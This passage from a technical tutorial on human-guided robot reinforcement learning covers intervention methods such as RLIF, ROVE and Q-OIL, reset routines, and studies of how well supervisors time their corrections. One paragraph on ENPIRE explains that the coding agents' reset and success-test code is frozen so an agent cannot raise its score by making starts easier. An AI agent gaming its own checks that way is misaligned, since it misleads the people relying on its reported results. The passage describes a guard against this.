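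Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of operator skill by having two people train the block-pushing policy. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to do the task, and the unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI averaged a success rate of around 74 per cent across the two runs. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent, with a lower confidence bound of 40 per cent. Two operators are too few to show how well SiLRI would work across a whole team.

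People can be inconsistent without struggling. Some may grasp an object from the left and others from the right, both successfully. SiLRI models the human as a single bell curve, so the average would point between the two grasps, possibly straight into the object. The large spread would weaken the pull towards that average but not remove it.

Zhao and colleagues also gave their operators written rules for intervening, because they found that correcting every small error made the policy depend on help. The operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, when the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the attempt run until it times out. If this happens twice in the same place, the operator intervenes earlier next time. After five failures in a row, the operator gives a full demonstration. In the rescue example, these rules would give the critic the failed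 pushes it needs. The rules are suitable only where hardware limits make failure harmless.

### Penalising the steps before an intervention

RLIF, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, learns from the fact that somebody intervened. It gives the step before the intervention a negative reward and trains the robot with reinforcement learning. If the penalty is 1, the risky start in the rescue example is worth −1 + 0.73 = −0.27, so the safe route has the higher value even if the software logs the wrong action at the rim.

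A supervisor using this rule only has to recognise trouble, not be good at the task. But the penalty applies at the command where the supervisor reacts, which may be some time after the mistake (about seven commands on the peg bench). The critic propagates the penalty to earlier commands, so with γ = 0.99 the mistake gets a value of about −0.93. A harmless movement 20 commands before the intervention gets −0.82, and keeps that value until the policy finds a way to continue without triggering an intervention.

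The rule also counts every mistake the supervisor misses as approved behaviour. If the supervisor looks away while the peg scrapes towards a cable, the log contains no penalty for that movement.

In the same trials with four people, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that RLIF, like HIL-SERL, did not learn within the allowed number of steps. The robot can learn from a penalty that something was wrong but not what to do instead, so slow learning is to be expected when it has few attempts.

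### Labelling actions as good or poor

For large pretrained policies, another option is to keep all the data and tell the policy which parts are good. The robotics company Physical Intelligence took this approach in November 2025 with π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model. Its training recipe, RECAP, uses a critic V(s) that estimates the value of a situation, and scores each short sequence of actions by its advantage:

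A = rewards during the sequence + V(situation afterwards) − V(situation before).

The policy trains on sequences labeled positive or negative and learns to produce both kinds. At run time, the software requests positive ones. Human corrections are labeled positive whatever their score.

*ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG, argues that trust in the human's corrections is misplaced on humanoid robots, because even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back just after taking over. *ROVE* therefore separates this adaptation stage from the recovery that follows, and uses the critic to score the human's actions too. It labels the 30 per cent of sequences with the highest advantage as positive.

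The rewards address the rescue problem. The robot receives −1 for each step, −500 for a failure without human help, and −500 when the adaptation stage ends. A situation 100 steps before the end of that stage and 300 steps before the finished task is therefore worth about −800, while a situation 300 steps before an unaided success is worth about −300. Without the penalty for ending the adaptation stage, both would be worth about −300.

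The critic is also deliberately optimistic. It weights errors by τ when the outcome was better than its estimate and by 1 − τ when the outcome was worse. If outcomes of −300 and −800 are equally common, an ordinary average is −550, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is −350. This prevents a few clumsy recoveries from making a recoverable situation look hopeless.

Optimism can also amplify labelling mistakes. With other settings unchanged, moving the penalty from the end of adaptation to the start of the takeover reduced success at erasing a whiteboard from 65 to 50 per cent. The difference was three trials in 20, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

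Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. On average, *ROVE* beat its own version of RECAP, but the two also used different critics, so the labels may explain only part of the difference. *ROVE* also beat a method that discarded low-scoring sequences and imitated the rest, which suggests that poor actions are worth keeping if they are labelled as poor. HG-DAgger, which copied every correction, did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

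### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL, the method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives each correction step a small bonus, which encourages the policy to explore where the human led it. They had studied how people intervene and found that corrections are often far from ideal, so they wanted guidance that the task reward could later override.

With only one critic, a bonus can teach the robot to favour actions that lead to an intervention. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is again 0.9, and the policy has begun to favour the human's lift at the rim. The lift is now worth 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31. The critic passes this value back to the previous action, the drag that caused the intervention, which becomes worth 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18. Of that, 0.45 comes from the bonus. A three-step insertion without help is worth only 0.73, so the critic now assigns a higher value to the drag.

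Longer corrections make the leak worse. Ten consecutive correction steps with a bonus of 0.5 each add about 3.3 to the value at the start of the correction, which is more than three times the reward for success.

Q-OIL uses two critics to prevent this:

- The task critic moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic moves towards r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), with b = 0 outside corrections.

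The policy is trained on the optimistic critic's values, plus a small term for imitating the corrections. Both critics use the task critic to estimate future value, and the task critic is trained without bonuses. The bonus therefore raises the value of the lift to 1.31 but leaves the drag, which has no bonus of its own, at 0.73.

The bonus in the robot experiments was much smaller, at 0.025, or 0.1 with pretrained policies. In simulation, Q-OIL's success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew. A small navigation example showed that this happened because the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck.

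Teegavarapu and colleagues trained policies on a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised all the training, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

The group also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained policy on a two-armed robot. The comparison method, which combined imitation of corrections with reinforcement learning, was the same as Q-OIL with a bonus of zero.

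| Task | Method | Full task completed | Test attempts | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into bag pocket | Without bonus | 0% | 30 | 25.2% |
| Bottle into bag pocket | Q-OIL | 50% | 30 | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans | Without bonus | 30% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Pouring coffee beans | Q-OIL | 70% | 10 | 10.7% |

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus does not distort the final policy, because it fades as interventions become rare. When the policy makes the same movement by itself, it receives no bonus, so the average bonus for that movement shrinks. But people still controlled 18 per cent of the steps in the bag run, so the bonus may not have faded much by the time training stopped.

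### Choosing a rule for the peg bench

These results do not give a clear ranking, since each group tested its own method against its own versions of the other methods. The quality of the corrections seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated a supervisor who always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods, but it fell behind as the supervisor got worse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it was the best method for the first ten minutes and later lost its lead.

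For peg insertion, reinforcement learning with a small imitation term is a reasonable start, because success is easy to define and the critic can eventually improve on the supervisor. Q-OIL's bonus is then easy to add, as long as the second critic is added too. A group that has to avoid failed attempts, and so has almost none in its data, would do better with weighted imitation like Sirius.

### Marking ends, time-outs and interventions

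All the methods that use a critic also depend on how the log marks the end of an attempt. The usual target is

r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, a′),

where d is 1 at a true end and 0 otherwise. At a true end nothing of value can follow, so the second term disappears. A seated peg is a true end. A time-out usually is not, because only the clock stopped the attempt, and the critic should still estimate what would have followed.

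Suppose the five seconds run out when the peg is five steps from being seated. With γ = 0.99, that position is worth 0.95. If the software marks the time-out as a true end, the critic is trained toward a value of 0 for it. If this happens on one visit in four, the estimate falls to about 0.71, although nothing is wrong with the position. Zhao and colleagues also stopped attempts at a limit of 90 to 200 steps, but they handled time-outs correctly by setting d to 1 only for success. If the deadline is part of the task, a time-out is a real failure, but the policy needs the remaining time as an input.

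An abort ends the attempt if the supervisor stopped the arm because it was about to break something, but only cuts the attempt off if the reason was unrelated, such as a phone call.

Dangerous aborts may also need a penalty. With Zhao and colleagues' step cost of 0.05 and discount of 0.97, staying stuck forever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.97), or about −1.7. An abort that counts as a true end with no penalty is worth 0, so training would favour provoking an abort over staying stuck. The penalty has to exceed about 1.7 to reverse this. The peg bench has no step cost, so a penalty of 1 would be enough.

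The penalty for an interruption should go to the robot's last command before the stop. The command during the stop is to stand still, and penalising it would teach the robot that standing still is dangerous.

An intervention does not end anything. The attempt continues under human control, and the critic should go on estimating its future across both the takeover and the hand-back. The peg bench could use the following scheme:

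| Event | Action to record | Future value | Reward or flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg seated | Last executed command | None | 1 |
| Five seconds run out | Last executed command | Estimate from the last image | 0 |
| Supervisor stops a dangerous movement | Robot's last command before the stop | None | −1 |
| Supervisor stops for an unrelated reason | Last executed command | Estimate from the last valid image | 0 |
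| Supervisor corrects the robot | Human's command | Estimate from the next image | 0, marked as human |
| Supervisor resets the scene | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The reset needs particular care when the software stores attempts one after another. If the software treats the first image of the new attempt as the result of the last action in the old one, the critic learns that jamming the peg returns it to its starting position above the hole. Before anyone touches the board, the software has to record an image of the last action's result.

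During corrections, the log should also keep the robot's proposed command in a separate field. The critic should not treat that command as executed, but the group will need it to check how much the policy and the supervisor disagreed, or to retrain later with a different rule.

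## Resetting the scene between attempts

The reset determines where the next attempt starts, and therefore what the robot practises, even though it adds nothing to the log. A few tasks need no reset. For the rest, the reset can be done by a person, a script, a fixture, or a reset policy (a learned policy that puts things back). Many setups combine these methods, because an automatic reset that works 95 times in 100 still leaves five for a person to do.

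### Resetting by hand

To reset the peg bench, the supervisor has to put their fingers where the gripper works, so the order of the steps matters more than speed. A sensible order is:

1. When the attempt ends, the software saves the last image and stops sending the policy's commands.
2. If the peg is free, a script lifts the arm to a parking position. If the peg is stuck, the script moves the controller's target to the peg's actual position, so that the arm stops pressing.
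3. The supervisor waits until the arm is still, then blocks all motion with the bench's safety function. A pause in the training program is not enough.
4. The supervisor reaches in, frees and straightens the peg, and moves the board to its next position.
5. The supervisor takes both hands and any tools out of the box, and checks that nobody else is within reach.
6. From outside the box, the supervisor releases the block and presses the key that starts the next attempt.

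Step 2 matters because a compliant arm keeps pressing on a stuck peg. If someone pulls the peg free while the controller is still active, the gripper moves towards its target, probably with the person's fingers in the way. If two people share the bench, whoever reached in should also restart the arm.

If each reset takes ten seconds, as assumed earlier, 100 attempts need about 17 minutes of handling. If five attempts end in jams that each take a minute to clear, the handling time rises to 21 minutes.

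The supervisor also controls how much the starting arrangements vary. Suppose the plan is to place the board anywhere within 3 cm of the centre along each axis. A supervisor who chooses positions by feel may soon keep it within 1 cm, because a small shift is quicker and looks varied enough. The starts then cover a ninth of the planned area. Under the plan, about 178 of 200 attempts would have started outside that smaller square.

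A tired supervisor may also put the board back where the robot last succeeded, especially after several failures in a row. The success rate then rises even though the policy hasn't improved. A test won't reveal either habit if the same person places the board the same way.

Practice on a narrow set of objects can have a similar effect. In *Don't Start From Scratch*, Walke, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to put a toy tiger on a lid, then tested it with three other toy animals it had not practised with. It succeeded with these animals in 15 of 30 attempts after 360 trials, but in only 5 of 30 after 600 trials. They attributed the drop to the growing share of training data that came from the tiger.

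To keep supervisors from placing the board by habit, the software can choose each position at random and show it as an outline over the camera image. The supervisor moves the board until it matches the outline. This adds a few seconds to each reset. Someone can later use the saved starting images to check how much the positions actually varied.

### Scripts and fixtures

A script can reset the scene if the software knows where everything is when the attempt ends. On the peg bench, the peg normally stays in the gripper, so a script can pull it straight up and move it to a new starting point.

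The script can also vary the starts without anyone touching the board. In the SERL experiments, Luo and colleagues started each attempt with the gripper at a random point in a region measuring 10 cm by 10 cm for inserting a component into a circuit board, and 20 cm by 20 cm for routing a cable into a clip. The software gave the policy the gripper's position relative to where that attempt began, rather than its position on the table, so moving the start 3 cm left had much the same effect as moving the board 3 cm right. A group at the University of Washington used SERL on a peg task with 3D-printed parts, and after 19 minutes of training the policy succeeded in 100 of 100 tests.

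Mechanical fixtures can also reset the scene. A tray with a sloping floor rolls a ball back to the middle, and a spring closes a drawer. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) mentions more elaborate examples from earlier work with robot hands, including a second arm scripted to put the object back in the hand.

Scripts and fixtures tend to return objects to the same place every time, so variation in their positions has to be added on purpose. A script also keeps running even when the scene isn't in the state it was written for. If the peg stays wedged in the board while the gripper lifts away, the next attempt starts with an empty gripper and cannot succeed. The script should check for the peg, for example by measuring how far the gripper has closed, and call the supervisor if the peg is missing.

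### Leaving out the reset

A robot that practises reaching for random points in the air needs no reset, because each attempt can start where the last one ended. Most tasks don't allow this. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attempt to train without resets on a simulated task in which the robot swings a ball on a string into a cup. Once the policy had caught the ball, it earned the most reward by keeping the ball in the cup, so it stopped practising the catch. The policy then failed when a test started with the ball hanging below the cup. On the peg bench, a seated peg would stay seated for the same reason.

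Their own method, Leave No Trace, adds a reset policy that takes the ball out again. It learned the catch without any manual resets.

### How Leave No Trace works

The method trains two policies at the same time. The forward policy earns reward for doing the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and objects to a starting arrangement. Each policy has its own critic, and both can learn from every recorded step, whichever policy was in control.

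The reset policy's critic also decides how far the forward policy may go:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The software computes Q_reset(s, a), the estimated value of taking that action and then letting the reset policy take over.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) is at least a threshold Q_min, the robot carries out the action.
4. If it is lower, the robot does not carry out the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an early abort.
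5. If no abort occurs, the reset policy takes over when the forward policy's time is up.
6. If the last N resets have all ended outside the set of acceptable starting states, a person resets the scene.

Suppose that on the peg bench the reset policy earns 1 for bringing the peg back above the hole and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9 per step. If a proposed command would leave the peg free, the reset policy could return it in three steps, so the value is 0.9³ = 0.73. If a second command would push the peg hard against the rim, the reset policy would also need three steps but would succeed only half the time, so the value is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot carries out the first command and aborts the second.

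The threshold also penalises distance. A return that always succeeds but takes seven steps is worth 0.48, so the robot would abort that command too, even though nothing is wrong with it. With a discount of 0.99, a certain return stays above 0.5 for up to 68 steps, or almost seven seconds on the peg bench. At that discount, the three-step return that succeeds half the time is worth 0.49, so the robot would still abort that one.

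The limits on the forward policy loosen as the reset policy improves. If an untrained reset critic gives values near zero, almost every command triggers an abort and the robot stays close to its start. The reset policy then practises short returns, their estimated values rise, and the forward policy is allowed to go further. If the robot doesn't move in the first minutes, the threshold is probably too high.

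Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. They report these results:

- In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent, and the task took no more steps to learn.
- On pushing a puck to a target, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though somewhat more slowly.
- For a robot running along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and also ended with a higher reward, because ordinary training wasted time after each fall waiting for a reset.

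The thresholds in the pushing and running experiments, such as 10 and 80, are on a different scale from the 0.5 used here. In those experiments, the reset reward could reach 1 at every step, so the discounted sum of rewards could be at most 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

N, the number of failed resets allowed before the robot calls for a manual one, sets how long the robot may stay stuck. On the pushing task, calling after one failed reset required 64 per cent fewer manual resets than resetting manually after every attempt. Waiting for four failures reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, but the reward fell by up to a quarter. Repeated attempts can also damage real hardware. Four tries at pulling out a jammed peg may bend something, so a limit of one or two would be better on the peg bench.

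Another experiment swapped the roles of the two policies. The robot started with the peg already in the hole, the forward policy pulled it out, and the reset policy had to put it back. Early aborts kept the peg near the hole, so the first insertions were short. As the reset policy improved, the insertions started from further away. A policy that practised only insertion, from outside the hole, never learned it. But the successful run took about a million steps before it stopped needing manual resets, which would be 28 hours of motion at the peg bench's ten commands a second. The University of Washington group needed 19 minutes because SERL needs far less data and started from demonstrations.

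An early abort blocks actions that the robot may be unable to undo, but it is not a safety stop. The reset critic would give a high value to a movement that hits someone's hand if the arm could still return easily to its starting position.

### Where the reset critic is least reliable

The critic is a network trained on situations the robot has already been in. In a new situation it can only extrapolate, and its estimate may be too high because the data contain no similar failed resets. Suppose the peg has never left the gripper during training. When it first starts to slip, the image looks much like earlier ones that ended in a successful return, so the critic may give a value of 0.8 just before the peg rolls under the board. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.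 The method therefore reduces repeated accidents more than first ones.

To make unfamiliar states easier to recognise, they trained an ensemble of critics, usually 20. Suppose three critics value an action at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. There are three ways to combine them:

| Rule | Aborts if | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | All the values are below the threshold | Continue |
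| Realist | The average is below the threshold | Continue, since the average is 0.6 |
| Pessimistic | Any value is below the threshold | Abort |

In the grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when the threshold was too high. On the larger tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, and having an ensemble mattered more. With a single critic, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

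On a real robot, the software also has to judge from camera images whether a reset succeeded, whereas in simulation it can read the position of every object directly. If the software mistakes a tilted peg for a good start, the reset critic learns that the actions leading there are easy to undo.

### Tasks that reset one another

It is hard for a single policy to reset the scene when an attempt can end in many different ways. Gupta and colleagues divided the resetting among several tasks that the robot was learning anyway. Their robot, an arm with a four-fingered, 16-joint hand, had to turn a three-pronged object to a given angle in its palm. A robot often drops the object in this task, and a person would normally have to pick it up.

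The robot learned four main tasks: moving the object to the centre of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm, and turning it there. Each task had its own policy, critic and data. A person made a graph showing which task should come next in each situation. At fixed intervals, the software looked up the current situation in the graph and started the matching policy. If the object fell out of the palm, the robot went back to centring it and picking it up, which restored the scene and gave the robot more practice at both tasks.

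After about 60 hours of training without human intervention, the robot turned the object successfully about 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to pick up a pipe and insert it into a hose fitting on the wall, with a success rate above 60 per cent. The experiments simplified the learning problem by using a script to position the arm for picking up, keeping the fingers fixed during the insertion, and tracking the object with a motion-capture system in the turning task.

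In simulation, Gupta and colleagues compared this with using one forward policy and one reset policy. In the tasks of inserting a light bulb and dunking a basketball, the robot with one reset policy never got to practise the later stages.

The graph relies on the end state of a successful task being a valid start for the next, but it does not ensure that the starts are varied. A centring policy can earn full reward by leaving the object in the same spot and at the same angle every time, and the pick-up policy then learns only that one grasp. Gupta and colleagues added a task that moves the object around to reach unfamiliar arrangements. They found that the starts varied enough in practice, although they did not train the policies to cover the whole range of possible starts.

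Running for sixty hours takes little labour if nobody has to stay, but that requires hardware that can last that long. The hand was designed for long use and could run for more than 100 hours on contact-heavy tasks without breaking.

### Occasional help from a person

Robots can learn faster if they start with useful skills and a person steps in now and then. In Walke and colleagues' ARIEL system, a policy first learns from recordings of other pick-and-place tasks. For a new task, the software searches for one earlier skill to adapt for doing the task and another for undoing it, and the robot alternates between them.

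A person still reset the scene on a schedule because objects got stuck where the arm could barely reach them or couldn't reach them at all. Across the real tasks, the person did this every 20 to 30 attempts, or about every 20 to 30 minutes. In one real task, each attempt lasted 20 steps and the person reset the scene every 400 steps, or 20 attempts.

On three tasks with toy animals, success rose from 3 of 30 attempts before practice to 23 of 30 after 600 trials over nine hours. For each of four harder tasks, such as putting a ring on a peg, the group added about 40 demonstrations. Success on these tasks rose from 18 of 40 attempts to 36 of 40 after 100 trials over an hour and a half. In simulation, learning with occasional resets worked almost as well as resetting after every attempt.

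This schedule requires three to five manual resets per 100 trials. At a minute each, these take up to five minutes, compared with 17 to 21 minutes for the hand resets on the peg bench, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The person also has to come back every half-hour, which makes it hard to do anything far from the robot.

With a fixed reset schedule, the robot is unable to practise for half the interval on average if the object gets stuck at a random moment between two resets, and the person makes an unnecessary visit if it doesn't get stuck. PAINT, a method from 2022, has the robot request help only when it appears to be in an irreversible state, meaning one it cannot return from by itself. This saves visits if the robot recognises such states. If it misses one, it could stay stuck indefinitely, so a limit on failed resets is still a useful back-up.

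SERL includes a simpler version with one forward and one backward policy, each with its own critic and reward. Luo and colleagues tested it by having the forward policy move an object from the right-hand bin to the left-hand one and the backward policy return it. Training both policies took 105 minutes, and they then succeeded in all 100 test attempts. This task is close to ideal for the method, because undoing it is about as hard as doing it and the bins help keep the object within reach. Luo and colleagues caution that the arrangement may not suit every task and describe learning without resets as an open problem.

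### Getting up after a fall

When a walking robot falls, resetting means returning its body to a standing pose. This is easier to learn than putting objects back, because the goal is always the same and the robot can sense much of its state without cameras.

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) trained such a reset policy for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. Each attempt began by dropping the simulated robot from about half a metre, facing any direction and tilted by up to 135 degrees to either side. At first the robot earned reward only for rolling the right way up. Once upright, it also earned reward for matching a standing pose. The random drops gave the policy a far wider range of starting positions than a person could safely set up with a real robot.

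The policy worked on all the real surfaces in the study, including grass, carpet and memory foam, without further training. It recovered by rolling and jumping upright, while the manufacturer's recovery movement took more than ten seconds.

The robot also has to stay in the practice area. Smith and colleagues trained their robot to walk both forwards and backwards, and before each attempt the software chose the direction that would bring the robot closer to where it had started, so walking backwards served as the reset for walking forwards. The robot's estimate of its position, which came from its own sensors, drifted over several attempts. A group using this method outdoors would therefore still need a boundary and someone to carry the robot back occasionally.

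### Reset routines written by software agents

In 2026, groups began to use AI coding agents to write the code that resets the scene. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) describes the most developed example, a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley that ran on eight stations with two arms each.

In the first stage, coding agents write the safety limits, the reset routine and the test for success, and improve them with feedback from people, who also record a few minutes of successes and failures for the success test. The group then freezes this code. In the second stage, the agents try different ways of training the policy and use the frozen routines to reset the scene and score the results. Freezing the code keeps an agent from improving its score by making the starts easier.

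A reset can involve many steps. After an attempt to insert a graphics card into a motherboard, the reset routine finds the board and the slot in the camera image, grips the card, checks the gripper's torque to confirm the grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. The planning software chooses a path that avoids collisions. The reset routines also check for failures and try again.

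Many of these resets place the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as holding a pin just above its hole. This saves practice time on easy movements. The policy learns only the movements after that point, so another routine has to get the pin there when the robot is in use. The code can also vary the positions at each reset. For the graphics card, the range of positions was much wider than in earlier work.

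Nobody was watching each station to step in. If a robot crossed a safety limit, the attempt counted as a failure and the reset began. The grippers could apply only a limited force, so a misaligned pin made the robot stall instead of breaking something.

On pin insertion, the time to reach a near-perfect success rate fell from more than 90 minutes with one robot to about 40 minutes with eight. The reported success rates, some of them 99 per cent or higher, allow the robot up to eight retries per attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44 per cent of them would reach 99 per cent in eight tries. Xiao and colleagues point out that they are not independent, because the robot has to recover from its previous failure. Because they include retries, these rates are not comparable with SERL's 100 successes in 100 single attempts.

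The results also depend on the agent. All three agents in the comparison pushed a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed at the real version. A group copying this approach should expect to spend most of its own time on the first stage, since every later result depends on the reset and the success test.

### Whether a collision should trigger a reset

Training programs often reset the scene as soon as the robot hits something. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues questioned this for wheeled robots learning to drive around obstacles in simulation. An immediate reset takes the robot away from the kind of place where it needs practice.

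Each attempt had a budget of K collisions. The robot received a penalty for every collision, and the critic treated each one as the end of the attempt. But the simulated robot continued from where it was until it had collided K times, so with K = 2 it got one more chance after its first collision.

Robots with a budget of two needed at least 37 per cent fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50, 70 and 80 per cent. At the end of training, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time in the training environment, compared with 93 per cent under immediate resets. In an environment they had not seen before, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent. These figures are averages over ten training runs per method.

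A budget of 50 did worse than immediate resets throughout training. A robot stuck against a wall can hit it dozens of times at almost the same angle, and these near-copies crowd out more useful data.

All the training took place in simulation, where a collision breaks nothing, and the real robots in the study ran only finished policies. The results are therefore no evidence that a real robot should carry on after a crash. The crash may have bent the gripper or nudged a camera, which would make everything the robot records afterwards misleading.

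On the peg bench, a light touch on the rim is part of the task, and the policy should be allowed to keep trying until the five seconds run out. If the force limit trips or the arm hits anything other than the board, the attempt should stop and the supervisor should inspect the bench before the next one.

### Choosing a reset and noticing when it fails

The choice depends mainly on how attempts end. A group can go down this table and take the first row that describes its task.

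| How attempts usually end | Suitable reset | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| In a state that is also a valid start | None | Checking that the robot still practises the whole task |
| With every object in a known place | Script or fixture | Jams and dropped parts |
| With objects in varying places, all within the robot's reach | Reset policy, or several tasks that reset one another | Objects that get stuck |
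| With breakage, spills or objects out of reach | By hand | Every reset |

If a task falls in the last row, changing the scene may move it to a higher one. A raised edge around the tabletop keeps objects within reach, and a plastic cup full of beads can replace a glass of water.

Automating the reset also has to repay the time it takes to set up. It does so over n attempts if

n(h − fH) > S,

where h is the time a hand reset takes, f is the share of automatic resets that fail, H is the time a person needs to sort out each failure, and S is the set-up time. If a hand reset takes 10 seconds, 5 per cent of the automatic ones fail and each failure takes a minute, the saving is 7 seconds per attempt. An hour of programming then pays off after about 514 attempts. A single run of 200 attempts on the peg bench would not repay it, but three runs would.

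The script is probably worth writing for this bench, even for a single run. If it fails 5 per cent of the time over 200 attempts, the supervisor reaches into the box about 10 times instead of 200.

A failing reset can be hard to see, because the robot keeps moving and the success rate may even rise. These signs are worth checking during training:

- **The starts bunch together.** Plot the object's position at the start of the last 50 attempts. If they cover much less than the planned area, add random variation to the reset or go back to drawn positions.
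- **The robot does better after its own resets.** Every few hours, have a person place the object at 20 randomly drawn positions. If the policy succeeds 18 times in 20 after its own resets but only 10 times in 20 from these positions, the resets have become too easy.
- **Manual resets become more frequent.** They should fall as the reset policy learns. A rise after the early stage suggests a worn part, a shifted camera or a forward policy that has found a new way to get stuck.
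- **Resets take longer.** A script that used to work at the first try and now needs three is close to failing altogether.
- **Early aborts stop, or happen at almost every step.** If they stop while manual resets continue, the reset critic is too optimistic. If they happen almost everywhere, the threshold is too high or the reset policy is not learning.
- **The software accepts bad starts.** Look through 20 starting images that it has marked as valid. If even one shows an empty gripper or a tilted peg, correct the check before training continues, and remove the attempts that began that way.

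## How well supervisors time and carry out interventions

Varied resets give the robot useful practice, but what it learns also depends on when the supervisor steps in and how well they steer. Many methods assume that supervisors do both well. The studies that have measured timing and steering suggest that people usually take over after the robot has been struggling for a while, and that many of their commands are no better than the robot's own.

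### When people took over from a learning robot

The most detailed evidence comes from the human study that Teegavarapu and colleagues ran before designing Q-OIL. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The participants watched two camera views on a screen and steered with a SpaceMouse.

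To judge the timing, the group trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its critic as a yardstick. If people reacted to single bad commands, the robot's commands at the moment of takeover should have scored worse than its commands at other times. They scored about the same. The difference was in recent progress,

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}),

where V(s) is the critic's value for situation s and k is the number of steps it looks back. Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for every participant and every task. On the peg bench, such a supervisor would let a slightly crooked descent continue and take over once the peg had sat on the rim for a moment.

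Reaction time could explain part of this pattern. Someone who responds to one bad command may not take over until seven commands later, when the value has already fallen and the robot's current command looks ordinary. According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the instruction would have encouraged the behaviour the study found.

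### How the study scored corrections

The tasks gave a reward only for success, so the group could convert the critic's values into time. An action that leads to success in n steps is worth γⁿ, which gives

n = ln Q / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.80 means success is about 22 steps away, and 0.70 means about 35. The group divided the number of steps remaining after the person's command by the number remaining after the best command, so a perfect command scores 1 and worse commands score higher. Commands during interventions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. People may steer worse during an intervention because it starts wherever the robot got into trouble, while a demonstration starts from a tidy scene.

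Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of corrections made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from success than when the supervisor took over.

The group also compared the person's command with the robot's command in the same situation. The person's command had the higher value in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. Choosing between the two at random would give 50 per cent, so the lowest-scoring participant barely did better than chance.

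This count ignores how much better or worse each command was. Suppose six of a supervisor's ten commands each save three steps and the other four each waste one. The supervisor scores only 60 per cent but brings the robot 14 steps closer to success.

The critic also measures only the time to success. If a supervisor lifts the peg slowly to avoid bending it, the critic penalizes the delay and gives no credit for keeping the peg undamaged. A person may also use a different method from the reference policy, and the critic may undervalue a method that was rare in its training data. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's final policy often chose different actions from the human's, and they think this is probably because the two used different methods.

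The conversion to steps is also sensitive to errors in the critic. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in the value changes the estimate by 13 steps. A wrong command usually wastes about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so with 20 steps to go the score should be about 1.1. An average above 3 could mean that some commands did lasting damage, such as dropping the object, or that many were given very close to the goal, where each wasted step raises the score more. It could also mean that the critic overestimates the differences. The scores are therefore better for comparing interventions with demonstrations than for estimating how much time people wasted.

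A more direct test is to replay the same situation with and without help, as CSIRO did when it evaluated its alert policy.

### What experience changes

Experienced supervisors tend to wait longer before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO showed 27 people a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. Each scenario included a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per scenario by placing a waypoint on the map, after which the simulation stopped. The researchers later ran it forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would explore, and compared this with how much it explored without intervention.

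Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually in response to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. The others waited until closer to the planted failure to see whether the robot would free itself. Even so, one experienced participant stepped in and then admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

Experts consistently directed the robot away from trouble, while novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way and, in one scenario, sent it into the narrow tunnel.

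The robot explored significantly more with help from experts or intermediates than it did alone. The difference was not significant with help from novices (p = 0.13), though eleven people may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Some of the novices' interventions made the robot explore less.

In the third scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had little trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

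Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. These averages come from only 19 people, and all eight missing ratings were from novices or intermediates.

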